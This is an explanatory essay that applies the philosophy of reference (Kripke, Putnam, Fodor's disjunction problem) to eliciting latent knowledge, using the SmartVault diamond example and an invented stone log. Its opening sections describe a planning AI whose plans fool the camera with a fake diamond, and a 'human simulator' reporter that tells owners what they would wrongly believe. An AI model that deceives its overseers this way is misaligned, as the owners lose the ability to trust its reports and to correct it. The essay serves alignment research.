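# The disjunction problem for human words in machine world models: what "diamond" refers to when people have misapplied it

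## Reference, causes and a machine's model of the world

Eliciting latent knowledge, an open problem in AI safety, is the task of training an AI system to answer truthfully when people ask it about things they cannot check for themselves. A truthful answer to a question about diamonds has to be about the things people mean by "diamond", and philosophers of language have long disagreed over what ties a word to one kind of thing. Past use of "diamond" does not settle what it refers to, because people have also sincerely applied the word to glass and cubic zirconia.

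*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the AI side of the problem with an invented building, the SmartVault, which is full of sensors and actuators and built to protect a diamond. The owners can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work the actuators, so an AI does it. At the AI's core is a predictor, a model trained to take the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predict the footage that the camera would record next. People look at predicted footage and judge whether the outcome looks good. A second model learns to imitate those judgements, and the system searches through many action sequences for one that scores well.

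Some of those sequences are too complicated for any person to follow. Suppose one of them ends with the diamond gone and a convincing fake on the pedestal. The camera still shows a glittering stone, so the plan scores well. The owners could install more cameras, but that works only until the search finds a plan that fools those too. Christiano and colleagues would rather ask the system whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The predictor got the footage right by calculating what the plan would do to the room, so those calculations very probably contain some trace of the swap. If the owners could get a truthful answer out of them, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

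The example is deliberately clear-cut. Somebody quickly swaps the stone and runs off with the real one, and everybody agrees that this is robbery. Christiano and colleagues want a method that gets such clear cases right, and they set aside murkier ones, such as replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years.

### Two networks of variables

A world model is the set of internal variables with which an AI system represents and predicts its surroundings. To study how those variables relate to human words, Christiano and colleagues picture them as a Bayes net, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The net takes in the action sequence and the footage so far, and outputs a probability for each possible continuation of the footage. Its intermediate variables range from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the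 room. A real trained network would be much messier, but they doubt this would make the problem easier, and a method that fails on the simple Bayes net is already inadequate.

The people are also modeled as a network. They watch the footage, infer values for their own variables, and answer a question from whichever of those variables are relevant. Both networks describe the same room, and the translator has to connect them by answering human questions from the world model's variables. The literature on eliciting latent knowledge calls this component the "reporter".

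Christiano and colleagues give an example of a translator working properly. The human network has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine's network has a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. To set the human variable, the translator searches these points for the diamond and checks which of the human values covers its location.

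That recipe depends on how the translator "finds the diamond". Suppose the machine's variables record only which atoms are at each point and how they bond, with no variable labeled "diamond". The translator could look for carbon atoms in a particular crystal lattice, for any hard, clear stone that sparkles, or for anything that would look right to the camera. Each of these is a candidate referent, meaning a variable or combination of variables in the world model that a human word might be matched to. The translator can compute all of them from the same atoms, and the physics alone does not determine which one people mean. They all give the same answer while the vault is undisturbed, but not after the swap.

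Even if the right candidate has been found, a translator might not use it. Christiano and colleagues distinguish a direct translator, which maps the machine's variables onto the human ones to get the answer, from a human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone. After the swap, the direct translator answers "no" because the machine's variables register the theft, while the human simulator answers "yes" because a person watching the screen would. The two agree wherever people judge correctly, so training on easy questions does not by itself favour the direct translator.

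Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since turned that worry into a theorem. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, they proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. They stipulate what names refer to, though. Every variable in the environment has a unique name, and a question consists of one such name and a request for its value. This is a reasonable simplification for a proof about honesty, but it assumes that somebody has already decided which variable is called "diamond".

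In practice that decision may be hard because of ontology mismatch, where a world model's variables do not line up with human concepts. Christiano and colleagues describe several forms of it. People might think in terms of solid objects and liquids while the machine's variables describe atoms, or the machine might forecast the course of a society from large-scale regularities that never mention any individual's beliefs. They find the atoms case useful to picture but unlikely. They worry most about a mismatch that can't be described as higher-level or lower-level, and they point to large language models, where researchers looking inside recognise some of the structure but fail to recognise a lot of it.

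They assume throughout that a correct translation exists. They write that "there should be some 'correct' reporter", but admit they cannot say precisely what its functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the machine's variables correspond somehow to reality, since its predictions would otherwise fail, and that people's variables correspond to the same reality. The right translation should therefore go from the machine's variables to the world, and from the world to the human variables. They compare the situation to receiving, from aliens, the source code of a simulation that contains us. Working out which lines of code amount to tables and chairs might take years, but the match could be obvious once somebody found it.

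Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, argues that the central problem in eliciting latent knowledge is semantics, the question of what gives a belief or a sentence its meaning. The idea that beliefs correspond to the world as a map does to a territory is intuitive but hard to spell out. Nobody can look at the territory directly, so someone who judges whether another person's beliefs are true can only compare them with their own. Saying that the translation between a machine's model and human words should pass through reality is therefore not enough without a rule for which piece of reality a given word refers to.

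### Words for kinds

Christiano and colleagues offer no such rule, but one of their side examples suggests the kind they would accept. Imagine an AI whose world model includes viruses, and overseers who believe that flu comes from "miasma", or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI should say miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the overseers might still blame miasma, but the AI should not agree. Christiano and colleagues regard the case as too fuzzy to test a method on. Their reasoning, though, is that a word refers to whatever in the world is responsible for people's use of it, even if people's beliefs about that thing are badly wrong.

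The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave this way of thinking its classic statement in the early 1970s. They argued against the idea that a word refers by way of a description in the speaker's head. On this description view, a speaker associates "gold" with certain properties (yellow, heavy, a metal), and the word refers to whatever has all or enough of them.

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, argued that a thing can lack the marks on the list and still be gold, and can have them without being gold. Suppose that peculiarities of the air around gold mines had fooled everyone, and that gold is really blue. Newspapers would announce that gold is blue, not that it does not exist. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, has the marks by which people first identified gold, but it is not gold. He makes the same argument about tigers: if explorers found animals that looked exactly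 like tigers but turned out on examination to be reptiles, we would not conclude that some tigers are reptiles.

Gold and diamond are natural kinds, classes whose members share an underlying nature that explains their behaviour. Gold's underlying nature is its atomic number, 79. Diamond's is a lattice in which every carbon atom bonds to four others, which is why the stone is so hard. A look-alike is a thing of another kind that people mistake for the kind in question. Pyrites is a look-alike of gold, and cubic zirconia is a look-alike of diamond.

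If descriptions do not fix reference, something else must, and Kripke's answer starts with the names of people. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who talk to others, and the name spreads "from link to link". Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman without knowing anything that distinguishes him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. The chain fixes the reference, provided that each person who picks up the name intends to use it for whoever the previous speaker meant. In Kripke's example, a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Words for kinds spread in the same way, but their chains start with a sample. People pick out some stuff in front of them and use a word for the substance it is made of. A grounding is an occasion on which a speaker ties a word to something they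 are perceiving.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, reached much the same conclusion with a thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, with a duplicate of each of us, except that the liquid in its lakes has a different, complicated chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and an Englishman and his duplicate might have had identical thoughts whenever they said "water". Yet the Englishman was talking about H2O and his duplicate about XYZ, because those were the liquids around them when they learned and used the word. To be water is to be the same liquid as the local samples, and it may take any amount of scientific investigation to find out what counts as the same liquid.

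Putnam adds that speakers rely on one another's knowledge for their words to refer. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. Similarly, someone buying a ring can use "diamond" to refer to diamonds without knowing how to test the stone, because somebody in the trade knows how.

Kripke's and Putnam's accounts are close enough that many philosophers speak of a single "Kripke-Putnam" view. *Externalism without Essentialism* recounts that Putnam later moved away from Kripke's further doctrine that a kind has its underlying nature by metaphysical necessity. Translation doesn't need that doctrine. It needs only the outline the accounts share, in which speakers ground a word in samples and pass it along, and the word covers whatever has the samples' nature.

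Somebody building a translator would want this outline as a standard because it allows for human error. The people in the control room believe that the stone on the pedestal is a diamond, and they are wrong. A standard that defined "diamond" by their beliefs, or by the marks they check for, would come close to certifying a good enough fake. On the causal-historical account, they can be wrong about this stone, and about much of diamond chemistry, and their question is still about diamonds. The correct answer is "no" even if every human who looked would say "yes". The account also allows the machine's model to contain more information than people have. Chemists were still talking about water after they discovered its composition, and a machine's variables can likewise describe the stone in more detail than any gemmologist could without changing what "diamond" refers to. The machine doesn't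 need to already have a variable for "diamond", as long as its model can represent the samples and identify what shares their nature.

David Chalmers points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that if reference is fixed this way for people, it probably is for AI systems too. What a machine's variables represent would then depend partly on its causal connections to its surroundings, so nobody could translate them by examining the network's internals alone.

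An engineer needs a rule for deciding what a word refers to, and Kripke did not supply one. He insisted that he was offering a better picture of reference, not a full theory, and said that he was, among other things, "sort of too lazy at the moment" to work out exact conditions. He also knew that some conditions must be missing. A causal chain may well run from children's use of "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but the children are probably not talking about the saint. So only some causal links carry reference, and his outline gives no way to tell which.

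The sorting cannot be put off for "diamond". An application is an occasion on which someone calls a particular thing by a word. Some of the stones in the early groundings of "diamond" may well not have been diamonds, and a great many of the things people have applied the word to since then certainly were not. Kripke and Putnam both saw this possibility and hedged. Kripke has "gold" refer to the substance found in "almost all" of the sample, and Putnam's water is the same liquid as "most of the stuff" that people have called by the name. But a customer who calls a cubic zirconia a diamond because he takes it for one makes a misidentification, which is an application to a thing of the wrong kind because the speaker took it for the right kind. The cubic zirconia caused that use of the word just as surely as a diamond would have. If causes settle what the word refers to, why doesn't "diamond"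 mean diamond-or-cubic-zirconia, so that the vault's translator could truthfully say "yes" after the swap?

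## How past mistakes make "diamond" refer to diamond or its look-alikes

What "diamond" refers to depends partly on which stones people have taken for diamonds and how they came to do so. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and misuse of the word "diamond"* (2012), a US rule for jewellery sellers, describes diamond as a mineral of essentially pure carbon with a hardness of 10 and a refractive index of 2.42. Hardness is given on the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by their ability to scratch one another. The refractive index measures how sharply a material bends light.

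Three look-alikes matter most here. Cubic zirconia is a synthetic crystal of zirconium oxide. Moissanite is silicon carbide, which is rare in nature, but factories grow it for jewellery. Paste is jewellers' glass.

| Stone | Made of | Mohs hardness | Refractive index | Thermal conductivity (W/m·K) | Passes a thermal probe | Facet edges look doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | carbon | 10 | 2.417 | about 2,000 | yes | no |
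| Moissanite | silicon carbide | 9¼ | 2.648 and 2.691 | about 400 | yes | yes |
| Cubic zirconia | zirconium oxide and a stabiliser | 8–8½ | 2.15–2.18 | about 2 | no | no |
| Glass (paste) | mostly silica | about 5–6 | about 1.5–1.7 | about 1 | no | no |

The hardness and refractive index of the three crystals come from *Synthetic Moissanite* (Nassau, McClure and colleagues, 1997). The thermal conductivities and the figures for glass are typical round values.

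A jeweller touches the warm tip of a thermal probe to a stone to measure how quickly the stone draws off heat. Diamond conducts heat roughly a thousand times better than cubic zirconia or glass, so the probe easily distinguishes it from them, but not from moissanite. Nassau and colleagues tested 23 near-colourless moissanites on four such instruments, and every stone registered as "diamond" on all four. The company selling moissanite had supplied the stones, and Nassau sat on its board, but independent gemmologists agree that the two are confused. In a laboratory note, the Gemological Institute of America (GIA, 2020) attributes the confusion to moissanite's hardness and thermal conductivity.

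A jeweller can identify moissanite with a loupe, a magnifying glass, because the crystal splits light into two rays and makes the facet edges on the far side of the stone look doubled. Cutters line up the crystal so that the doubling disappears when one looks straight down through the top. To see it, the jeweller has to tilt the stone. Glass and cubic zirconia show single edges, as diamond does, so they pass this test. The moissanite company also designed an instrument that detects moissanite by checking whether near-ultraviolet light gets through the stone. When Nassau and colleagues tried it on other colourless imitations, nearly all of them gave the "diamond" signal, so the instructions tell jewellers to use a thermal probe first. A jeweller who owns only one of the two instruments will fail to detect some look-alikes.

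Chemists have made the mistake too. In the early 1890s Edward Acheson produced silicon carbide by accident while trying to grow diamond. Henri Moissan, after whom the mineral is named, found natural grains of it in a meteorite from Canyon Diablo in Arizona. He first took them for diamond and identified them as silicon carbide only in 1904.

### Four ways of misapplying the word

Moissan made an honest mistake, or misidentification. Somebody may have made another when they submitted a 9.71-carat stone to GIA's Californian laboratory as a rough diamond. The stone was moissanite, and Tsang (2017), a gemmologist at the laboratory, reported no evidence of deliberate deception.

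Someone who fraudulently calls a look-alike a diamond knows it isn't one, but a successful fraud usually leads someone else to make an honest mistake. A 2020 GIA note describes a 1.02-carat moissanite inscribed with the report number of a real diamond of the same weight. The forger knew the stone was not a diamond, but a customer who trusted the inscription would have believed it was.

In loose talk, people call a look-alike a diamond without being mistaken or trying to deceive anyone. For example, a woman may say that she is wearing her diamonds tonight when she and her friends all know that the necklace is glass.

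In the fourth case, some of the stones in the early groundings of "diamond" were look-alikes, perhaps colourless quartz. The people who called them diamonds were helping to establish the word, not misusing an established one. *Covariance II*, Cummins's discussion of Fodor's theory of how mental symbols get their meaning, gives an extreme version. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that the children practise catching shrews. A girl called Broomhilda has trained on shrews all her life and has never seen a mouse. Cummins holds that her mental symbol still means mouse, because the purpose of the training is to catch mice. If that is right, a word can refer to a kind that has never prompted the speaker to use it.

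Under the naive causal standard, a word refers to whatever kinds of thing have caused people to apply it. This is the simplest way to turn Kripke's picture into a rule an engineer could implement. Taken literally, it makes "diamond" refer to look-alikes as well as diamond, because a look-alike is among the causes in all four sorts of misapplication. For example, the paste necklace helped cause the remark about wearing diamonds.

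Someone building a translator can throw out any application of "diamond" that looks like a lie or a joke. Philosophers who wanted a causal theory of meaning could not do this, because they were trying to explain how anything physical comes to be *about* anything else. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, therefore required the explanation to do without notions like belief and meaning. Asking whether the speaker believed that the stone was a diamond would assume what the theory was supposed to explain. Throwing out lies and jokes still leaves the honest mistakes, and also the look-alikes that people called diamonds when the word was first introduced, since those applications were sincere.

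### The stone log

The worked example from here on is the stone log, an invented record of 1,000 stones and whether the person who examined each one called it a diamond. Everyone who called a stone a diamond did so sincerely. A laboratory examined 200 stones with proper equipment, and people in shops and homes examined the other 800 by eye or with a thermal probe.

| Kind of stone (invented figures) | In the laboratory | of which called "diamond" | By eye or thermal probe | of which called "diamond" | Total applications | Share of applications |
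|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 100 | 100 | 400 | 390 | 490 | 83.9% |
| Moissanite | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 8.6% |
| Cubic zirconia | 80 | 0 | 320 | 40 | 40 | 6.8% |
| Glass | 10 | 0 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 0.7% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 800 | 484 | 584 | 100% |

The laboratory identified every stone correctly. Elsewhere, people called all 50 moissanites diamonds, as expected where they trust the probe, and people judging by eye mistook a minority of the zirconias and glass stones for diamonds. People also failed to recognise ten real diamonds. The log records 584 applications of "diamond", 94 of them to look-alikes.

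Under the naive causal standard, "diamond" refers to every kind of stone that prompted at least one of the 584 applications in this log. There are four such kinds, so the word refers to anything that is diamond or moissanite or cubic zirconia or glass. This is a disjunctive referent, meaning a referent of the form "A or B".

The procedure doesn't depend on how often people made a mistake, so one person mistaking one glass stone for a diamond would have been enough to make "diamond" refer to glass as well. Unless someone specifies that only cut glass counts, a vault with a glass window would then always count as containing a diamond.

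### If the word means the disjunction, nobody was wrong

Fodor's 1984 paper gave this difficulty its best-known form. He was writing about symbols in the mind, but the argument also applies to words. Suppose that things of one kind, S, regularly cause uses of a symbol, and that things of another kind, T, sometimes do too. If a symbol represents whatever its uses correlate with, "S or T" is a better candidate for its meaning than S, because it also accounts for the uses that T caused. Those uses are then correct, whereas we would like to say that the symbol means S and that they are errors. In the stone log, diamond accounts for 83.9% of the applications and the four-way disjunction accounts for all of them, so on this view all 94 people who called a look-alike "diamond" were right.

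Boghossian gives the general reason in *Naturalizing Content*. To misapply a word is to apply it to something outside its extension, the set of things it is true of. The naive rule puts every cause of a word's use inside its extension, so under that rule no one can misapply a word.

The disjunctive reading still leaves errors in the log, but in different places. All 1,000 stones now count as "diamonds", so anyone who said that one of the other 416 look-alikes was not a diamond said something false. The laboratory, which had judged all 200 of its stones correctly, now counts as wrong about 100 of them, and the customers who trusted their thermal probes did better. This reading also makes the US rule for jewellers look strange. The rule treats selling anything else under the unqualified word "diamond" as unfair or deceptive, but on this reading a seller who calls a moissanite a diamond is telling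 the truth.

Cummins argues that look-alikes can set off a word reliably enough to count, because some mistakes are systematic. A person who always takes shrews for mice does so reliably, and even a one-off mistake will look reliable if the circumstances are described in enough detail. In the log, the moissanites are a systematic case, since they passed 50 times out of 50 outside the laboratory. Cummins points out that the naive theorist must then treat any evidence that a symbol misrepresents something as better evidence that we have misdescribed what the symbol means.

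Fodor was not quite the first to see this. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, find the essential point in Fred Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983). Dretske was one of the Wisconsin philosophers whose theories Fodor was criticising.

Roche and Sober quote a 1987 passage that shows Fodor thought a causal theory had to distinguish two cases where different kinds of thing each suffice to prompt a symbol. In the first, the symbol means either kind, as "sibling" applies to both brothers and sisters. In the second, the symbol means only one kind, and people misapply it to the other. The disjunction problem is the difficulty of explaining, on a causal theory, why a word means A and is sometimes misapplied to B, rather than meaning "A or B". Knowing which kinds have prompted a word cannot solve it, because brothers and sisters have both prompted "sibling",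 just as diamonds and their look-alikes have both prompted "diamond".

### Starting from clean samples

A natural response is to count only the applications that taught people the word. Dretske proposed something like this. While someone is learning a symbol, a teacher makes sure that only the right things prompt it, and that period settles the meaning. Later uses prompted by anything else are false. Suppose an apprentice learns "diamond" in a laboratory from genuine diamonds alone, then goes to work in a shop and calls a moissanite a diamond. On Dretske's proposal the apprentice is wrong, which is the verdict we want.

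Fodor thought the proposal hopeless. There is no particular moment when someone stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest. More seriously, if a moissanite had turned up in the laboratory during training, the apprentice would have called it a diamond. So the training tied the word to diamond-or-moissanite, even though the apprentice never saw a moissanite.

This argument relies on what would have prompted the word as well as on what did. Fodor could appeal to hypothetical cases because Dretske himself gave them weight. In a variation on Putnam's thought experiment, Dretske considered someone on a planet with both H2O and XYZ who learns "water" from XYZ alone, and concluded that this person's concept covers both. The same reasoning oddly implies that if near-colourless moissanite would have fooled an eighteenth-century jeweller, the jeweller's word "diamond" already covered it, even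 though it reached jewellers only around 1998.

Dretske could reply that the teacher would have corrected the apprentice. Fodor agrees that this separates the two cases, but objects that it makes the teacher's intentions determine what the symbol means, when a causal theory is meant to explain intentions too. A developer can still collect the teacher's corrections as data. Their usefulness depends on whether the person giving them can tell moissanite from diamond, so the developer also needs some reason to prefer the laboratory's verdicts to the shop's.

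### Trouble without error

Correct uses of "diamond" can raise the same problem as mistaken ones. Someone might ask a woman what stone is in her engagement ring while the ring is in a drawer at home, and she might correctly answer "a diamond". The question is one of the causes of her answer, so the naive causal standard, read strictly, would include questions in the referent of "diamond" alongside the four kinds of stone.

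The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use an example of this kind to argue that the disjunction problem differs from the problem of false belief. Asking someone what kind of animal has the name Fido may make them think of a dog. They believe nothing false, but a causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not about the question. In Boghossian's example, a thought about platypuses leads to a thought about cows. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, conclude that "the disjunction problem" is a label for a cluster of related problems that may not all have the same solution.

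The stone log avoids this complication by tracing each application to the stone under examination. That is sensible, but whoever keeps the log has already decided which of an application's many causes matters, and the naive standard gives no rule for deciding this. A repair that deals with the 94 misapplications might therefore still not cover the case of the woman and her ring.

### What the vault's owners would hear

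Suppose thieves take the diamond from the SmartVault and leave a moissanite, which is a crystal of silicon carbide. The owners ask whether there is still a diamond on the pedestal. The machine correctly predicts that the stone there is silicon carbide. But the translator has matched "diamond" to the disjunctive referent (diamond, moissanite, cubic zirconia or glass), so it answers "yes". That answer is true by the naive causal standard, so training the system to be more honest would not change it.

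The owners could ask whether the particular stone they bought is still in the building. The right answer is then "no" whatever "diamond" means. This helps only with a stone they have already singled out. If they ask the system to buy them a diamond, or to confirm that a new delivery consists of diamonds, they still depend on what the word refers to.

Fodor's reply to Dretske makes things worse for the owners. If the referent includes whatever *would* prompt people to use the word, the thieves aren't limited to the four kinds of stone in the log. A photograph of the diamond placed in front of the camera would count as a diamond, as long as the owners would look at it and say "that's a diamond". On this version of the standard, the direct translator that Christiano and colleagues wanted and the human simulator they feared would give the same answer whenever the owners were fooled.

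## The majority-of-uses repair

Under the naive causal standard, the four pieces of glass that people in the stone log called diamonds count as much as the 490 real diamonds. The obvious repair is to go by the majority of uses. Most of the things people called diamonds were diamonds, so perhaps the word refers only to those, and the other 94 uses were mistakes.

### What the philosophers meant by "most"

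Kripke and Putnam both allowed for a few bad samples, but they counted different things. Kripke imagined a naming ceremony in which people define gold as the substance that almost all of the items in front of them are made of. If a few items are fool's gold, people will reject them as not really gold. If the sample is much more mixed, he thought people might decide that there are two kinds of gold, or they might give up the word. His "almost all" covers only the original sample, so it doesn't matter how often people misapply the word afterwards.

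Putnam did count later uses. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he considers someone who points to a glass and says that this liquid is called water, assuming it is the same as most of the stuff the community has called "water" on other occasions. If the glass contains gin, the speaker doesn't want anyone to accept the definition. So the majority is a check on whether the glass holds a good sample. Putnam also counts stuff rather than occasions, which can make a large difference. Someone who mistakenly calls their paste necklace "my diamonds" once a week for thirty years has misapplied the word about 1,500 times, but to only one necklace. The stone log avoids this problem by recording one verdict for each stone.

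Gareth Evans used "Madagascar" as an example of a name that changed what it refers to, and *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang, 2017) discusses the example at length. The name originally referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and applied it to the island. He meant to use the name as the sailors he heard it from did, so an unbroken chain of speakers leads from us back to the mainland. On Kripke's picture, we should still be referring to the mainland, but we refer to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century, long after Marco Polo's death.

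Evans concluded that a speaker's use of a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information that the speaker associates with it. For "Madagascar" that source is now the island. Yang objects that a name can refer to something other than the dominant source. Suppose a reclusive author writes a novel about an invented writer called J.D. Salinger, and a dishonest publisher sells it as the real Salinger's biography. Most of what the public believes about "Salinger" then comes from the novelist. People who use the name still refer to the real Salinger, though most of their beliefs about him are false.

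The philosopher Michael Devitt kept the naming ceremony but denied that it alone fixes what a name refers to. Bianchi (2020), in *Reference and Causal Chains*, quotes Devitt's remark that his cat Nana's name is "multiply grounded" in her. Whenever someone uses the name while perceiving the cat, they tie it to her again. As Yang explains the theory, Marco Polo grounded "Madagascar" in the island, and the name changed its reference once most of its groundings were in the island. On this view, one bad sample does little harm because later groundings outnumber it. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) gives a similar account of the causal theory of kind words, in which an initial naming and "probably" later groundings fix what a word refers to.

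On this theory, misidentifications are groundings too. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. Kripke holds that the name "Jones" refers to Jones, even though the speakers were looking at Smith. Devitt holds that the speakers themselves refer partly to each man. Bianchi objects that Devitt has lost Kripke's main insight, that ordinary speakers take over a word with its reference already settled.

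If later groundings count, they can explain why "Madagascar" now refers to the island rather than the mainland, following Marco Polo's mistake. But then calling enough cubic zirconia "diamond" could also change what "diamond" refers to. If later groundings don't count, no amount of zirconia can change what "diamond" refers to, but "Madagascar" should still refer to the mainland, which it doesn't.

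### Share and success rate

Even with the whole log, there are two ways to find the kind that "mostly" causes a word. Under the majority rule, a word refers to the kind that caused most of its applications, so one calculates what share of the 584 applications each kind caused. Under the best-trigger rule, a word refers to the kind whose members most reliably prompt people to use the word when they encounter them, so one calculates what share of each kind's stones people called diamonds.

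The best-trigger rule is adapted from a theory of mental symbols in Rupert's *The Best Test Theory of Extension* (1999). The theory gives each kind of thing a "success rate" for each symbol, which is the number of times things of that kind have prompted the symbol divided by the number of times they have prompted any symbol. The symbol refers to the kind with the highest rate. Horses may cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse does prompt a thought, it is nearly always a "horse" thought, so the success rate of horses is probably above 99%. A cow on a dark night may also prompt "horse", but cows usually prompt "cow", so their rate for "horse" is lower and the symbol refers to horses.

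Applying Rupert's principle to the stone log extends it beyond what he intended. He limits it to one person's simple mental symbols for natural kinds, where the person has no prior intention about what the symbol should refer to. His most likely example is an infant's symbol for "object". An adult's word "diamond" probably falls outside the principle, and pooling the verdicts of many speakers extends it further. Still, it gives engineers a rule that is easy to state and run. The table assumes that anyone who examined a stone and didn't call it a diamond called it something else.

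| Candidate referent | Applications it caused | Share of all 584 (majority rule) | Stones examined | Success rate (best-trigger rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 490 | 83.9% | 500 | 98.0% |
| Moissanite | 50 | 8.6% | 60 | 83.3% |
| Cubic zirconia | 40 | 6.8% | 400 | 10.0% |
| Glass | 4 | 0.7% | 40 | 10.0% |
| Diamond or moissanite | 540 | 92.5% | 560 | 96.4% |
| Crystal (all but glass) | 580 | 99.3% | 960 | 60.4% |
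| Any of the four | 584 | 100% | 1,000 | 58.4% |

If the only candidates are the four kinds of stone, "diamond" refers to diamond under both rules, and the 94 misapplications are errors. This is the result we want, but it depends on the numbers in the log and on excluding the last three rows from the candidates.

### Where the majority rule breaks

The majority rule's result depends on how common the look-alikes are. Suppose people examine 100 diamonds and 1,850 zirconias, and call them diamonds at the same rates as before. They apply the word to 98 diamonds and 185 zirconias. Under the majority rule, "diamond" now refers to cubic zirconia, although people are no worse at telling the stones apart. The vault's translator would answer "no" while the real diamond sat on the pedestal, and "yes" after a thief replaced it with a zirconia.

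At these rates the change happens once there are about ten zirconias for every diamond. That ratio is realistic. Commonly quoted estimates for the late 1990s put world output of cubic zirconia at around 400 tonnes a year, against roughly 25 tonnes of mined diamond, much of it fit only for industrial use. Weight is a crude guide to the number of stones, since zirconia is considerably denser than diamond, and the 10% error rate in the log is invented. But nobody thinks the meaning of "diamond" depends on these figures. The best-trigger rule avoids this problem, because making more zirconias doesn't make any one of them more convincing.

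The majority rule also favours disjunctions because, as Fodor argued, a disjunction covers every application that its parts cover, so its share is never smaller than theirs. In the log, diamond-or-moissanite has a larger share than diamond, and the disjunction of all four kinds has a larger share than either. Anyone who uses the majority rule therefore has to exclude disjunctive referents separately, although the rule was supposed to explain why they are excluded.

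Even a ban on disjunctions wouldn't be enough, because "crystal" is a legitimate scientific category and not a disjunction. Diamond, moissanite and cubic zirconia are all crystals, so crystals caused 99.3% of the applications of "diamond". The majority rule would therefore make the word mean crystal, even with the ban.

### Where the best-trigger rule breaks

The best-trigger rule doesn't need to ban disjunctions, because a disjunction can't have a higher success rate than its best part. The combined rate is an average of the parts' rates, weighted by the number of stones in each part, and an average can't exceed its largest value. Diamond-or-moissanite, for example, scores 96.4% because it combines 500 diamonds at 98% with 60 moissanites at 83.3%.

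Rupert's rates also depend only on what has actually happened. A kind that has never prompted any symbol in someone gets a rate of zero by stipulation, so the eighteenth-century jeweller's "diamond" doesn't cover moissanite. The drawback is that a few unusual encounters can determine what a symbol refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives an example in which one kind prompts a symbol on four occasions out of six, and another on three out of three. Under Rupert's rule the symbol refers to the second kind, although the first prompted it more often.

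The stone log contains a worse example. Diamond has the highest success rate in the table only because the laboratory correctly rejected ten moissanites. Outside the laboratory, people called all 50 moissanites diamonds, a success rate of 100%, and recognised 390 of the 400 real diamonds, a rate of 97.5%. In the shops and homes, "diamond" therefore refers to moissanite under the best-trigger rule, and a translator that had learned the word there would say "yes" after a thief swapped in a moissanite. Adding one moissanite that the laboratory rejected wouldn't change this result, because 50 out of 51 is still slightly more than 98%, but adding two would.

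This failure is quite general, because a good look-alike can match the popular idea of a kind better than some real members do. For example, every moissanite passes the thermal probe test, while a person judging by eye may reject a real diamond that is dirty or badly cut.

The averaging that protects the rule against disjunctions also makes it favour classes that are too narrow. Suppose 300 of the log's 500 diamonds are brilliant-cut, with a standard pattern of facets designed to make them sparkle. People recognise all 300, but only 190 of the other 200. Brilliant-cut diamond then scores 100%, the rest of the diamonds score 95%, and diamond as a whole scores 98%. Under this rule, "diamond" therefore refers only to brilliant-cut diamond, and calling a rough or emerald-cut diamond a "diamond" is a mistake.

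Whenever some members of a class are called "diamond" more reliably than others, a narrower class will score higher than the whole. This narrowing can continue until the class contains exactly the 584 stones people called diamonds. That class scores 100%, and it includes all 94 look-alikes that fooled somebody. Unless the best-trigger rule limits which classes are eligible, it can make every application of the word in the log correct, as the naive standard does.

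### The look of a diamond

Both rules also have trouble with the fact that diamonds reach people only through appearances. Light from the stone forms an image in the eye, or heat flows from the probe into the stone and a needle moves. These events are causes of the word too, and they are closer to the speaker than the stone is. The distality problem is the difficulty of saying why a word refers to the object and not to a nearer link in the causal chain, such as the object's appearance. ("Distal" means far from the speaker.)

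Another candidate is the class of stones that passed whatever test the examiner was using. If everyone went by their test, this class caused all 584 applications, so its share is 100%. Its success rate is also 100%, because everyone who saw a stone pass called it a diamond. Diamond scores lower under both rules. For the vault's owners, who see the stone only on a screen, the corresponding class is whatever looks like a diamond on camera.

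There is a simple reason why appearances do so well under the best-trigger rule. Suppose that the word depends on the stone only by way of its look, so that once we know how a stone looked, learning that it was a diamond tells us nothing further about whether the speaker said "diamond". Then

P(word | diamond) = P(look | diamond) × P(word | look) + P(no look | diamond) × P(word | no look).

P(word | diamond), the probability of the word given that a diamond is present, is another weighted average. If 95% of diamonds have the right look, and people apply the word to 99% of stones with the look and 5% of stones without it, then they apply it to about 94% of diamonds. As long as a diamond can sometimes lack the look, the word is always more probable given the look than given a diamond, and adding more data doesn't change this.

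### Seven rules and 240 combinations

Perhaps a cleverer way of counting would solve both problems. Roche and Sober tested this idea on what they call purely probabilistic causal theories. In such a theory, what a belief is about depends only on the things that can cause it and the probabilities connecting those things to the belief. They discuss perceptual beliefs, but their reasoning applies equally to calling a stone a diamond.

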